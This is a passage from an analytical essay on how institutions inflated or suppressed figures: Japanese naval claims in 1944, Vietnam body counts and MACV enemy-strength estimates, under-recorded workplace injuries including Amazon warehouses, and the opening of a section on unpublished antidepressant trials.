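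The next day the navy added that about six of the larger American carriers had survived almost undamaged, along with about ten of the converted ones. This effectively withdrew the Formosa claims. The private count for Leyte Gulf had one large carrier sunk and about six others damaged, which together with the six undamaged ones makes about 13. Only about six would have been left if the navy had really sunk ten of 16 at Formosa.

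The army's leaders had these figures and still found them encouraging. One comment recorded on 27 October was that things had gone well overall and only one more push was needed. At 10.25 that night Takushiro Hattori, head of the army's operations section, telegraphed the Philippines that the American carrier force had undoubtedly suffered an almost annihilating blow, and called for every available force to go to the decisive point. The Fourteenth Area Army, which had to fight the battle, did not receive the navy's estimate of the surviving carriers.

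Hattori was among the first army officers to learn the real losses at Midway. The men who knew them in 1942 used that knowledge to move the landing force out of danger. In 1944 they had a fairly accurate private estimate but sent their own field commanders something close to the public version.

Inoue's evidence does not refute Yamada's, because most of it concerns a later date. Estimates that the army received on 26 and 27 October cannot show what it believed on the 18th. Most likely, the Formosa claims prompted the move to Leyte, and leaders who had committed themselves to it did not reconsider when better figures arrived. Campbell's argument about governments that promise success in advance fits these leaders fairly well. Judging how much the false victory still mattered by the end would require a record of how the army's leaders argued between 18 and 27 October.

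The navy also withheld some information internally. The Navy General Staff learned of most ship losses at Leyte Gulf on the same day or the next. But the Combined Fleet knew about the four lost carriers by 26 October at the latest, and the General Staff did not hear until the afternoon of the 27th. Nobody had told one officer at the Combined Fleet's headquarters about the doubts over the Formosa claims, so he was still subtracting the ships that his own headquarters had declared sunk. He wrote in his diary on the 26th that he could not understand how many American carrier groups there were.

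Other historians think the false figures contributed less to the defeat. Woodward thought Toyoda might never have believed the extreme claims, and might have concluded only that the American carriers were weak enough to give his battleships a chance. History of War puts more weight on the Japanese aircraft lost off Formosa, which left the remaining carriers without air groups and most of the fleet without air cover. Many of those aircraft were lost before Tokyo had announced a victory, so the false announcements could not have caused those losses.

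But the claims added to that loss. On 15 October Toyoda ordered an all-out pursuit of the supposedly beaten fleet. According to History of War, the navy transferred another 600 aircraft to Formosa, including those meant for its carriers. Two of the three strikes on 15 October found no ships, and the Americans beat off the third, inflicting heavy losses.

Yamaguchi told USSBS that the Japanese then carried out only a fifth of their plan to reinforce the army in the Philippines, because of American submarines, aircraft based in China and a shortage of oil.

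## Body counts and enemy strength in the Vietnam War

American commanders in the Vietnam War could rarely measure progress by ground taken. Washington never let them mount a large ground invasion of North Vietnam, or of Laos, through which the North sent men and supplies to South Vietnam. Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that they put much of their hope in attrition instead. If they killed communist soldiers in the South faster than the enemy could replace them, the enemy's forces would shrink until it gave up. Staff officers called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point".

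The strategy depended on estimates of how many of the enemy had been killed and how many were still fighting. Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, produced both estimates and had reason to want a high body count and a decline in enemy strength.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, was famous for his love of statistics, but Moïse doubts that the military would have relied on them much less without him. Some statistical measures did harm early on, much as Campbell's law predicts. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols went to the most crowded waters, where they could search many boats quickly, and neglected places where they were more likely to find the enemy.

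### From a body to a statistic

After a fight, soldiers counted the enemy bodies they could find, and their officers reported the number up the chain of command. MACV, the US command in Vietnam, then added an allowance for wounded men whom the enemy had evacuated. For every 100 known dead, it assumed that another 28 would die of their wounds or be permanently disabled. By 1967 it had raised that number to 35, which increased the estimate of enemy losses by about 5 per cent for the same body count (135 ÷ 128 ≈ 1.05).

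The allowance also enlarged any figure invented lower in the chain of command. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and led the American forces against Iraq in 1991, recalled that people would radio him after a battle to ask for his body count and, when he said he didn't know, tell him to make one up. Eventually he would give a number such as 250 to get rid of them. At the 1967 rate, MACV would have turned that figure into about 338 permanent losses. Schwarzkopf said in Deseret News' *Schwarzkopf says body counts used in Vietnam were a big lie* that the system had forced him to take part in a lie.

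An officer with a low body count could be denied promotion. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, adds that field commands usually lasted only six or twelve months. An aggressive officer could raise his body count in that time but could not win over a province.

Some units checked their body counts. A former tank crewman writes in *Myth*, an essay on a veterans' website, that a senior officer had to verify every report his units made. More than once, his crew carried bodies out of remote places on the backs of their tanks so that an officer could see them.

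But a body was not proof that an enemy had been killed. In 1969 Sergeant Roy Bumgarner killed an irrigation worker and two teenage duck-herders, dropped weapons around the bodies and reported three enemy dead. An officer checking the report would have found three bodies with weapons beside them. According to the journalist Deborah Nelson, Bumgarner was said to be in a body-count competition at the time. A court martial convicted him after angry villagers demanded an investigation, but it only fined him $582 and reduced his rank.

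Captured weapons were still a useful check on larger totals, since what Bumgarner did was unlikely to have been repeated thousands of times. *A My Lai a Month* describes Operation Speedy Express, which the Ninth Infantry Division carried out in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969 with support ranging from helicopter gunships to B-52 bombers. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but, by Askonas's account, captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The enemy probably recovered some weapons and lost others in the mud, but so few are hard to explain unless many of the reported dead were unarmed civilians or did not exist. The army promoted the division's commander, Julian Ewell.

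### What the generals thought of the count

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general and political scientist, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. According to Frank Jones's 2026 account for the U.S. Army War College, 64 per cent completed it. Of the generals who responded, 61 per cent said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, which compared enemy dead with friendly dead, a misleading way to estimate progress.

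These percentages correspond to about 111 replies and 68 generals who thought the counts were often inflated. Those 68 would be 39 per cent of all 173 generals even if everyone who did not reply would have defended the counts. Many of these men had received the reports and passed them on, so they had little reason to discredit them. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one as writing that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their dismissal.

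The survey cannot show how much the counts were inflated. A general could tick "often inflated" whether he thought the usual report was too high by a tenth or by a factor of three.

### A dishonest count and a plausible total

Moïse thinks MACV did not greatly overstate the enemy's losses, although he accepts that officers exaggerated body counts wildly. He argues that most of the communist soldiers who died did so where nobody on the other side could count them. American artillery and aircraft bombarded huge areas that troops could seldom inspect afterwards. Disease must have killed a substantial number. Even after infantry fights, the communists might carry off their dead, or the Americans might be unable to search the ground. He thinks the uncounted deaths at least roughly matched the invented ones and may have outnumbered them.

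If 100 enemy soldiers die and American troops find 45 of the bodies, officers who double the count will report 90. Half of the reported bodies are made up, but the total is only 10 percent below the actual number of deaths.

The Americans claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers were killed in combat between 1965 and 1972. The Vietnamese government has since put its side's losses at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war. These totals can't be used to calculate a proper claim ratio, because the Vietnamese total covers more years and does not separate combat deaths from other deaths. Moïse also suspects that the Vietnamese figures, which are rounded to the nearest 100,000, are rough estimates rather than counts from records. He says only that the two totals are not obviously inconsistent.

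This is a much weaker check than the German loss returns provided for 1940, but it makes a very large overstatement unlikely. If the American total had been three times too high, only about 284,000 communist soldiers would have died in combat in those eight years. More than 800,000 of the 1.1 million deaths reported by the Vietnamese government would then have to have happened in other years, had other causes, or not happened at all.

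Askonas also thinks the total was fairly accurate, with an error of no more than 15 or 20 per cent, but his reasoning differs from Moïse's. He says that artillery and bombing produced the largest share of the body count, and that officers assessed those deaths more cautiously than infantry patrols did. Moïse says that troops seldom counted bodies after a bombardment. If Moïse is right, the estimates for artillery and bombing can't have been especially reliable, and the total was about right by luck.

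The historian Guenter Lewy estimated that about a third of the people counted as enemy dead were civilians. If so, about 570,000 of the 851,000 were soldiers, and the total would be right as a count of dead soldiers only if another 280,000 had died uncounted. Moïse's argument easily allows for that many, so both Lewy's estimate and Moïse's view of the total could be right.

The body count was still a poor guide to the war. The number of invented bodies depended on how much pressure officers felt, while the number of uncounted ones depended on factors such as the weight of the bombing. The two had no reason to rise and fall together, so a general who compared two battalions, or two months, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The measure also changed how units fought, which did harm even if the national figure was accurate. Askonas describes officers who sent men on unnecessary missions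 to raise their totals, and soldiers and villagers died on those missions.

### The ceiling of 300,000

MACV listed the enemy's forces in a regular document called the order of battle. In January 1966 it showed 79,600 regular combat troops, 16,911 support troops, 103,573 irregulars (village guerrillas and part-time militia) and 39,175 political staff. The figure for irregulars rose to 112,760 in May and then did not change until October 1967. The figure for political staff did not change from January 1966 to October 1967. Moïse writes that these exact-looking numbers were based on so little study that they hardly deserved to be called guesses. MACV nevertheless included them in the totals it gave to the press.

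By May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, had better estimates of enemy strength, which would have roughly doubled the count of political cadres and raised the count of guerrillas and militia by more than half. MACV's commander, General William Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. He blocked the change and ordered a review.

Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had reached similar conclusions from captured documents. In May the agency told the State Department the total was probably around 500,000, and one of its analysts, Sam Adams, had already put it at 600,000. The CIA and MACV argued through the summer. By then even the lowest numbers MACV's own analysts could argue for added up to well over 400,000, while the press had been given 297,000. On 19 August McChristian's successor, Phillip Davidson, wrote that headquarters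 "will not accept a figure in excess of the current strength figure" reported in the newspapers.

Harold Ford, a CIA officer who had worked on Vietnam, describes what followed in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the agency's own history. George Carver, who led the CIA's delegation to Saigon, cabled on 10 September that Westmoreland had in effect ordered his staff not to estimate enemy strength above 300,000. In July, Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, had privately told another CIA officer that he believed the figure was 500,000 but that "our hands are tied". Moïse cites MACV's own messages to the same effect, and Ford also criticizes the CIA for giving way. Both points support Ford's account, which could easily have been one-sided because the CIA was a party to the dispute.

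MACV's leaders discussed their reasons openly among themselves. Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, wrote, "We have been projecting an image of success," and feared that reporters would draw a wrong and gloomy conclusion from a higher total. MACV had also just predicted that the crossover point was near, and a higher estimate of enemy strength would have complicated the calculation behind that prediction.

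Abrams had a point, because much of the increase would have come from counting properly for the first time, not from new recruits. But MACV could have dealt with that by recalculating its earlier totals in the same way and publishing both, though this would have meant admitting that its earlier totals were far too low.

### A lower total by definition

Abrams and Westmoreland proposed to leave the militia out of the total. MACV's officers argued that militia members served part-time, that intelligence about them was poor and that they mattered little in battle. Some CIA officers also thought the evidence for a higher figure was too weak. Others replied that the militia did much of the work that uniformed troops did in the American and South Vietnamese armies, and sometimes fought.

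On 14 September Carver gave way and accepted a total of 249,000, with 85,000 political staff listed separately and no number for the militia. Participants disagree about whether his director, Richard Helms, had ordered him to settle. Helms recalled in 1992 that he had wanted an agreed figure and had not cared what it was.

MACV's order of battle for September still used the old categories and totaled 295,840. The October one left out the militia and the political staff and totaled 235,852, a fifth less, even though MACV had significantly raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops. Adding the 85,000 political staff back to the October total gives about 321,000, which is more than the September total even without the militia.

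MACV told the press that enemy strength had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000, but the first figure included part-time villagers and the second did not. There was a reasonable case for leaving them out, but not for comparing the two totals. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy could see its forces "steadily declining". A secret estimate issued to senior officials the week before explained that its categories had changed, but according to the CIA history, it put the low numbers at the front and the explanation deep in the text.

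The order of battle also became inconsistent with the body count once it left out the militia. Soldiers could hardly tell a dead militiaman from a dead guerrilla, so they presumably kept counting both, which meant that MACV was subtracting militia deaths from a total that excluded the militia.

### The regulars missing before Tet

At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities and bases throughout South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. MACV's order of battle for 31 January listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. Within a month, its officers had raised this figure to 77,800 in a report that apparently did not reach even the White House. By July they put the January figure at 93,501, which meant that about two in five of these troops were missing from the original count.

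Some of that was honest delay, because American intelligence usually took a while to learn of a new unit and North Vietnam had sent many men south in the weeks before the attack. But these were regular soldiers, so arguments about part-time villagers could not explain their absence. Davidson had told his officers in August that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced this was the truth. Moïse finds that within months the pressure had spread to the estimates of North Vietnamese regulars.

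In March 1968, the officer in charge of MACV's official estimates wrote to his wife about how his staff had arrived at them. In the part of the letter that the Harvard Crimson printed in 1982, he wrote, "We started with the answer, and plugged in all sorts of figures", and said that they then wrote estimates to show why those figures were right. Nobody has produced a similar admission from inside the RAF about its figures for 1940.

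The low strength figures and the high casualty claims soon contradicted each other. By the official numbers, the offensive had wiped out the entire North Vietnamese army in the South, yet that army was still fighting. The Crimson reports that Arthur Goldberg, a senior diplomat, pointed this out at a meeting of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers that March.

Moïse thinks warnings of an offensive might have been taken more seriously if MACV had admitted in January how fast enemy forces were growing. The low figures were only one reason for the surprise. In December the CIA's Saigon station had predicted a major offensive, but Carver, in Washington, had told the White House not to take the station's report as the agency's view.

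### Westmoreland's suit against CBS

The dispute first became public in March 1968, when the New York Times published an article based on leaked documents. Adams left the CIA and spent years collecting evidence. On 23 January 1982, CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy*, a documentary that used his evidence and accused military intelligence of "a conspiracy at the highest levels". Westmoreland sued for $120 million, which he promised to give to charity.

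He had some good arguments. The documentary let viewers believe that MACV had kept President Johnson uninformed. But in 1967 Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, had warned him that the press would "latch on to previous underestimate", so Johnson knew at least that enemy strength had been underestimated. CBS also gave little airtime to witnesses who denied any distortion.

Carver, too, continued to defend the figures he had agreed to in Saigon. He argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet attacks proved the figures had been roughly right. His argument is hard to reconcile with the period from 29 January to 22 June 1968, when communist forces fought without a pause and killed an average of 403 Americans a week, despite very heavy losses of their own.

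The trial lasted 18 weeks. Near the end, two of Westmoreland's former intelligence officers testified against him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Some Tell Admiration for General*, McChristian said that Westmoreland had refused to forward his higher estimates in May 1967, and Hawkins said that Westmoreland had called later ones "politically unacceptable". Westmoreland settled on 17 February 1985, days before the case was due to go to the jury. According to George Mason University's *CBS, Westmoreland Agree to Disagree*, CBS said in a joint statement that it did not believe he had been unpatriotic or disloyal in performing his duties "as he saw them". Westmoreland claimed victory, but according to Time's *It Was the Best I Could Get*, he won no money or retraction.

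Most of the jurors who spoke to reporters leaned towards CBS, and one leaned towards Westmoreland. Their views do not reliably show whether the programme was accurate, because American libel law required Westmoreland to prove both that it was false and that CBS knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. One juror, for example, was still unsure whether to believe the story after deciding that CBS believed it.

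Moïse, in an annotated guide to the dispute, finds that the CBS programme handled its central charge well, that officers deliberately held down the estimates of enemy strength. He faults it for implying that the president knew nothing and for casting doubt on Westmoreland's correct claim that Tet was a military defeat for the communists. He also thinks CBS broke the usual rules of journalism in choosing its witnesses, but that those it gave the most time were the ones telling the truth.

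### American deaths

The United States also published its own casualties every week, and Moïse considers the combat death figures quite accurate. The government had a motive to understate them, since they turned people against the war more than any enemy total did.

One explanation is that a false count of American deaths would have been exposed, because each dead soldier had a family and a home town, and reporters could add up the names. If so, American figures should have been less reliable wherever families and reporters could not check them.

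MACV at first counted 9,469 South Vietnamese soldiers killed in action in 1966, but the corrected figure was 11,953. The South Vietnamese reports it used had left out men who died of their wounds after reaching medical care. The low numbers encouraged American complaints that the South Vietnamese were not doing their share of the fighting, and no American family could have noticed the mistake. But MACV found the mistake itself in late 1967, which suggests carelessness more than design. After the American troops left, a much smaller office took over the count and missed about half of the deaths.

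The government was reluctant to declare a man dead if his body had not been recovered. It often waited years, then recorded the date of the declaration as the date of his death. Official statistics therefore show 237 Americans killed by hostile action in 1973, when the real number was 19, and slightly too few for the earlier years. The families knew these men were missing, but that did not prevent the error. Public scrutiny could probably catch a missing name more easily than a wrong date.

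These cases also suggest that the military's own paperwork mattered. When there was a body, the army had to file a death report, inform the family and find a replacement, so it needed an accurate record whether or not it published one. That record could take time to complete. Each day a MACV office reported the previous day's American dead, but only those whose reports had already arrived. The president received these incomplete figures and probably did not realise how far short they fell. The weekly totals released to the public were more complete.

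Good records still do not explain why the government published what they contained. The military could also count its own bombing of Cambodia, but families at home had no way to follow it. From March 1969 to May 1970 the United States bombed the country in secret, and the military systematically falsified the records. The Pentagon repeatedly gave congressional committees information about bombing in the region that it later found to be wrong, until it assigned an air force general to work out what American aircraft had done.

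At the start of 1961, about 900 or 1,000 American military personnel were in South Vietnam, more than an international agreement allowed, and the US government did not announce the number. Late that year, President John F. Kennedy decided to send so many more that hiding the number would have been pointless, and from then on the government regularly published reasonably accurate figures.

Families and reporters probably helped keep the weekly death figures truthful, but only because the army had an accurate count to publish. The German High Command had accurate records of its aircraft losses in 1940 but admitted only about half of those losses. The families of German airmen had no free press to compare the names of the dead with the communiqués.

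## Workplace injuries in company logs and in medical records

In the 1980s, the official US survey of workplace injuries relied on employers' reports and missed about half of all deaths from workplace accidents. After the National Academy of Sciences pointed out the shortfall in 1987, the government set up a separate count of deaths that draws on several sources. It kept relying on employers to report nonfatal injuries. Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues found in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (2006) that this method missed most of the serious cases in Michigan.

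### How an injury reaches the statistics

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, requires many employers with more than ten workers to keep a log of injuries. The employer decides what goes in it. An injury is "recordable" if it causes lost time, restricted duties, a transfer to another job or loss of consciousness, or if it needs more than first aid. OSHA lists 14 kinds of treatment that count as first aid. Closing a cut with adhesive strips is first aid but stitching it is medical treatment, so whether a cut belongs in the log can depend on how the doctor closes it.

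Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects data from the logs of about 241,000 worksites and estimates national totals. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reported that the bureau did not verify these data. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) audited logs at only about 250 worksites a year, out of roughly 130,000 in dangerous industries. Its inspectors usually came about two years after the injuries, when many workers had left, and were not always required to interview workers.

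Almost everyone involved can gain from a low count. OSHA uses injury rates to choose worksites for inspection, so recording fewer injuries makes an inspection less likely. Employers also worry about losing contracts if their injury rate is high, and about the cost of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages. A manager whose bonus depends on the injury rate also gains personally from a low one. Workers may not report injuries because they fear dismissal, or because their employer has promised the team a prize for a month without injuries and a single report would lose it for everyone.

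GAO also surveyed a random sample of 1,187 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in occupational health. More than a third said employers or workers had pressed them to give too little treatment so that an injury would stay out of the log. Like the evidence of pressure on officers' reports in Vietnam, the survey shows that the practice was common but not how many cases it kept out of the logs.

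### Matching names in Michigan

Rosenman and his colleagues measured the gap by comparing the names in the BLS survey with those in Michigan's compensation files for 1999 to 2001. They worked in a locked room at the bureau, whose staff reviewed every result before it left. They limited the comparison to people who had missed more than seven days of work and scaled the numbers up to cover employers outside the survey's sample.

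| In the BLS survey | In the compensation files | Average cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 13,685 |
| Yes | No | 17,115 |
| No | Yes | 48,579 |
| Total in either | | 79,379 |

The survey found 30,800 of these cases, or 39 per cent. The compensation files, in turn, lacked more than half of the cases employers had reported to BLS.

Some of the 17,115 survey cases with no match in the compensation files may have been failed matches. Nine in ten survey records had no social security number, so the researchers often had to decide whether a "Bob" in one file was a "Robert" in the other. Each missed match would count one injury twice, so they tried to prevent this by accepting doubtful matches. But even if all 17,115 cases were in the compensation files, the true total would still be 62,264 injuries, and the survey would have counted only half of them.

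Disputed claims are harder to allow for. The compensation files included about 22,000 requests for mediation or notices of dispute a year, compared with about 50,000 first reports of absences longer than seven days. An employer who denies that the job caused an injury will probably leave it out of the log, and sometimes the denial will be correct. Other omissions may have been unintentional, because in some larger companies one person kept the log and another handled compensation claims.

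### Estimating what neither list contains

Two incomplete lists can also be used to estimate how many injuries are missing from both. Suppose that an employer's log contains 60 injuries, a hospital's list contains 50, and 30 appear in both. The log has 30 of the hospital's 50 injuries, or 60 per cent. If it also has 60 per cent of all injuries, the total is

60 ÷ 0.6 = 100

Together, the two lists contain 80 different injuries, so about 20 are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

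The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an injury on one list is neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Suppose that another 100 workers hurt themselves and told nobody. Both lists would stay the same, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 200. Some workers do not report injuries to their managers or to compensation programmes, and *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 American studies of them. A broken leg is also more likely than a sore wrist to reach both lists, which again makes the estimate too low. Failed matches make it too high. If clerks overlooked ten of the 30 shared names, the estimate would rise to 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150.

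The Norwegian study *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* tested the method on deaths at work. Estimates based on two registers agreed, within their margins of error, with the number of deaths in four registers. This is encouraging, but the result may not extend to injuries such as strained backs, which are much easier than deaths to keep out of every register.

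In Michigan, Rosenman and colleagues estimated that another 15,654 serious cases were on neither list, which raised the total to 95,033 and lowered the survey's share to 32 per cent. The simple formula, applied to the statewide numbers, would have given about 140,000. The difference is probably because Rosenman's team calculated estimates separately for each facility and type of injury, then added them up. Since the result depends so much on how the method is applied, it deserves less trust than the count of 79,379 reported cases.

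Their best-known estimate, 869,034 injuries and illnesses a year in Michigan, is even weaker. It is three times the official 281,567 and assumes that the survey missed minor injuries as often as serious ones. But two earlier checks of employers' records, which they cite, found that lost-time injuries were under-recorded two to three times as often as injuries in general, so the true total was probably much lower than they estimated.

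Later studies also found large gaps, though not always as large as Michigan's. Boden and Ozonoff (2008) linked the same two kinds of records in six states. According to *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments*, the BLS survey missed almost 340,000 lost-time injuries, workers' compensation missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither system. In California, by contrast, workers' compensation captured about 75 per cent of lost-time injuries and the survey captured a similar share, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health*.

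*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* found 82,949 injuries in two sources and estimated that 13,522 more were in neither. Under-reporting was 22.6 per cent among workers in precarious jobs and 15 per cent among those in standard ones. The difference is consistent with workers not reporting injuries for fear of losing their jobs, although people in insecure jobs may also know less about how to report an injury.

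Amputations are a useful check on official figures because a lost finger is hard to mistake for a minor injury. In CDC's *Work-Related Amputations*, the Michigan researchers say they had assumed that the official system worked for such obvious cases. But Rosenman told Michigan Public (2013) that when they used medical records, they found more than 600 work-related amputations, compared with an official estimate of 250. The official estimate therefore left out almost 60 per cent of the amputations they found.

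Sampling can magnify such an error. The Michigan estimate relied on a sample of 5,000 to 6,000 employers, each representing others outside it. According to CDC's *Nonfatal Occupational Injury Surveillance Data*, when a sampled employer leaves out one injury, the estimate falls by several.

### Amazon's log and its first-aid stations

Matched records show how many injuries are missing but seldom why. A company's internal documents can reveal more about the reasons. In December 2024 the Democratic-led majority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, an investigation of Amazon's warehouses. It draws on internal documents and 135 interviews with workers. Amazon gave the committee 285 documents but no emails, and withheld several of the studies the staff asked for.

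Amazon counts all injuries for its own use and reports the recordable ones to OSHA. The staff treat the wide difference between the two rates as a warning sign. In its published reply, Amazon calls the difference a red herring, and it has a point, because small cuts belong only in the internal count.

OSHA's inspections are better evidence. At a New York warehouse, inspectors found that the company had failed to record 11 injuries in a month and a half, all of which needed more than first aid. At a Texas warehouse, only 7 per cent of 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 were listed as recordable. More than half of the injured workers visited the on-site first-aid station at least twice, and under OSHA's guidance, repeated treatment for the same injury may count as medical care.

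Amazon says that its stations give only first aid, that workers may see an outside doctor whenever they want, and that OSHA found only minor clerical errors. Eleven omissions at one site in six weeks seem like a lot for clerical error, but that doesn't prove any were deliberate.

Two other pieces of evidence bear on motive. A former safety specialist told the committee that staff had to do "everything in our power" to keep workers from going to a doctor and injuries from becoming recordable. Amazon fairly objects that such accounts are anonymous and come from a tiny part of its workforce. Second, a company slide from August 2022 encouraged first-aid staff to limit light duty to the day of the injury. Under OSHA's rules, restricted work on that day alone does not make an injury recordable. The advice is harmless if the worker has recovered by the next morning, but otherwise following it puts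 him back on full duty too soon and keeps the injury out of the log.

### Accurate rates, favourable comparisons

Amazon's public claims about its injury rate also depend on choices of definition and selection. The company says its recordable rate fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023. The committee's calculations from OSHA data agree closely:

| Year | Recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers |
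|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 |
| 2020 | 6.59 |
| 2021 | 7.64 |
| 2022 | 6.97 |
| 2023 | 6.54 |

But 2019 was an unusually bad year, 24 per cent worse than 2017. The improvement since 2017 is only about 10 per cent. Nearly all of the fall between 2019 and 2023 came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

Amazon compares its warehouses' injury rate with the national average for warehouses with at least 1,000 workers, which was 5.4 in 2023. The average for all warehouses was 4.8. Only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses were that large, but the company replies that the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 workers on average. Both statements can be true, since a few very large buildings can raise the average. The stronger objection is that Amazon runs about two-thirds of the country's large warehouses, so the average it uses as a benchmark is based mostly on its own warehouses.

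### Soteria, Elderwand and the pace of work

In March 2020, as the pandemic began, Amazon stopped issuing automatic disciplinary write-ups to its slowest workers. It also allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. The total injury rate fell 40 per cent below its 2019 level. To find out why, the team on an internal project called Soteria examined 42 possible factors in data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

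At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 per cent lower likelihood of a reported injury. The team asked Amazon to keep the pause on write-ups while the research continued, and to test giving workers additional flexible time off. Senior leaders refused both requests. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders wanted measures that reduced injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery.

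These results do not prove that pace caused the injuries. The pandemic changed many things in the warehouses at once. A worker already in pain may also slow down and get a write-up before reporting the injury, which makes the write-up look like the cause. The result for time off has another weakness: it covers only reported injuries, and someone with a sore back who can take two days off may never report the injury.

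Amazon says it never used Soteria, which its own economists found flawed. But when it resumed the write-ups in October 2020, it gave them to the slowest 3 per cent of workers, as the team had proposed in August, instead of the slowest 5 per cent. It later went back to 5 per cent.

After the Soteria team suggested a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brought each new set of shelves to a worker, Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. In 2022, Core AI's economists reported no significant causal link between speed and injury. Their data showed that workers who handled 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who handled 100, and they suggested that slower workers had greater "frailty".

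That result has the same weakness as Soteria's. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time, so some slow workers may have slowed because they were already hurt. It also had no data on the speeds managers demanded. A trial of the pauses could have answered the question much better than either analysis, but Core AI advised against it and Amazon did not run one.

Amazon tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state in 2021. Workers who spent at least a quarter of their shift away from picking items off shelves had half as many musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and tendons). Their picking rate fell from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was higher than at the start. One pilot at one site is not conclusive, but it suggests that a warehouse can reduce injuries without reducing output.

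The second project, Elderwand, looked at back injuries among pickers in warehouses with robots. The team estimated that a limit of 1,940 items per ten-hour shift would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by about 19 per cent. The average worker picked 2,398. The team proposed software that would impose a break on anyone working too fast, and planned a small test of how it affected operations. They warned that the sample would be "too small to statistically validate" any effect on injuries.

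Amazon now says this test showed that the intervention was ineffective. But an Amazon witness testified in a Washington state case that the software had been unable to enforce the limit, so the test didn't show whether a limit would prevent injuries.

In its broader defence, the company says that deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. It attributes the speed to storing products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, faster deliveries are little evidence of how fast warehouse staff work, and no evidence that the pace is safe.

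This evidence shows that Amazon's leaders turned down the first proposals because of productivity, but it does not prove that they believed the pace was safe or knew that it was not. The committee found no sign that they doubted the team's methods at the time, and the critical review came two years later. Amazon publicly cites flaws in the research as the reason to disregard it, but those flaws cannot explain the 2020 decision unless someone had already found them.

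### Rulings and settlements

Washington state's labour department cited Amazon for ergonomic hazards, meaning physical strain from the way it organised the work. By Amazon's account, a judge heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, and ruled that the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The judge cancelled the citations, and the decision survived an appeal. The ruling seriously weakens the committee's argument, although the department's failure to prove a hazard does not prove that none existed.

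On 19 December 2024, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement of OSHA's federal ergonomics cases at ten Amazon sites before any of the cases reached trial.

Amazon agreed to pay $145,000, more than 90 per cent of the penalties OSHA had sought in those citations, and to assess ergonomic risks at its warehouses every year. OSHA kept the right to inspect. The two-year agreement allowed either side to seek to end it after the first year.

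The settlement covered physical strain but did not resolve whether the injury logs were accurate. When the department announced it, federal prosecutors in New York were still investigating whether Amazon had run a fraudulent scheme to hide its true injury rates.

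## Drug trial results in journals and in the regulator's files

Drug companies in the United States submit their trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval to sell a drug. Doctors mostly learn about the same trials from medical journals. The FDA's file should contain every trial the company ran to win approval, so a researcher can count the ones that never reached a journal. The researchers who counted injuries in Michigan, by contrast, had to estimate how many cases were missing from two incomplete lists.

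The file is hard to manipulate because the FDA receives the plan, or protocol, of each trial before the trial starts. The protocol names a primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the trial succeeded. It also sets out how that outcome will be analysed. Afterwards the company must report the outcome by that method and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse.

### From 51 to 94 per cent

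Erick Turner, a former medical reviewer at the FDA, used these files to check the journals. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and others, 2008), he and his coauthors collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They then looked for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the drug company whether one existed, eventually by certified letter with a deadline for the reply.

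The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, 24 negative, and 12 neither positive nor clearly negative. The researchers called these 12 "questionable".

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
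| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

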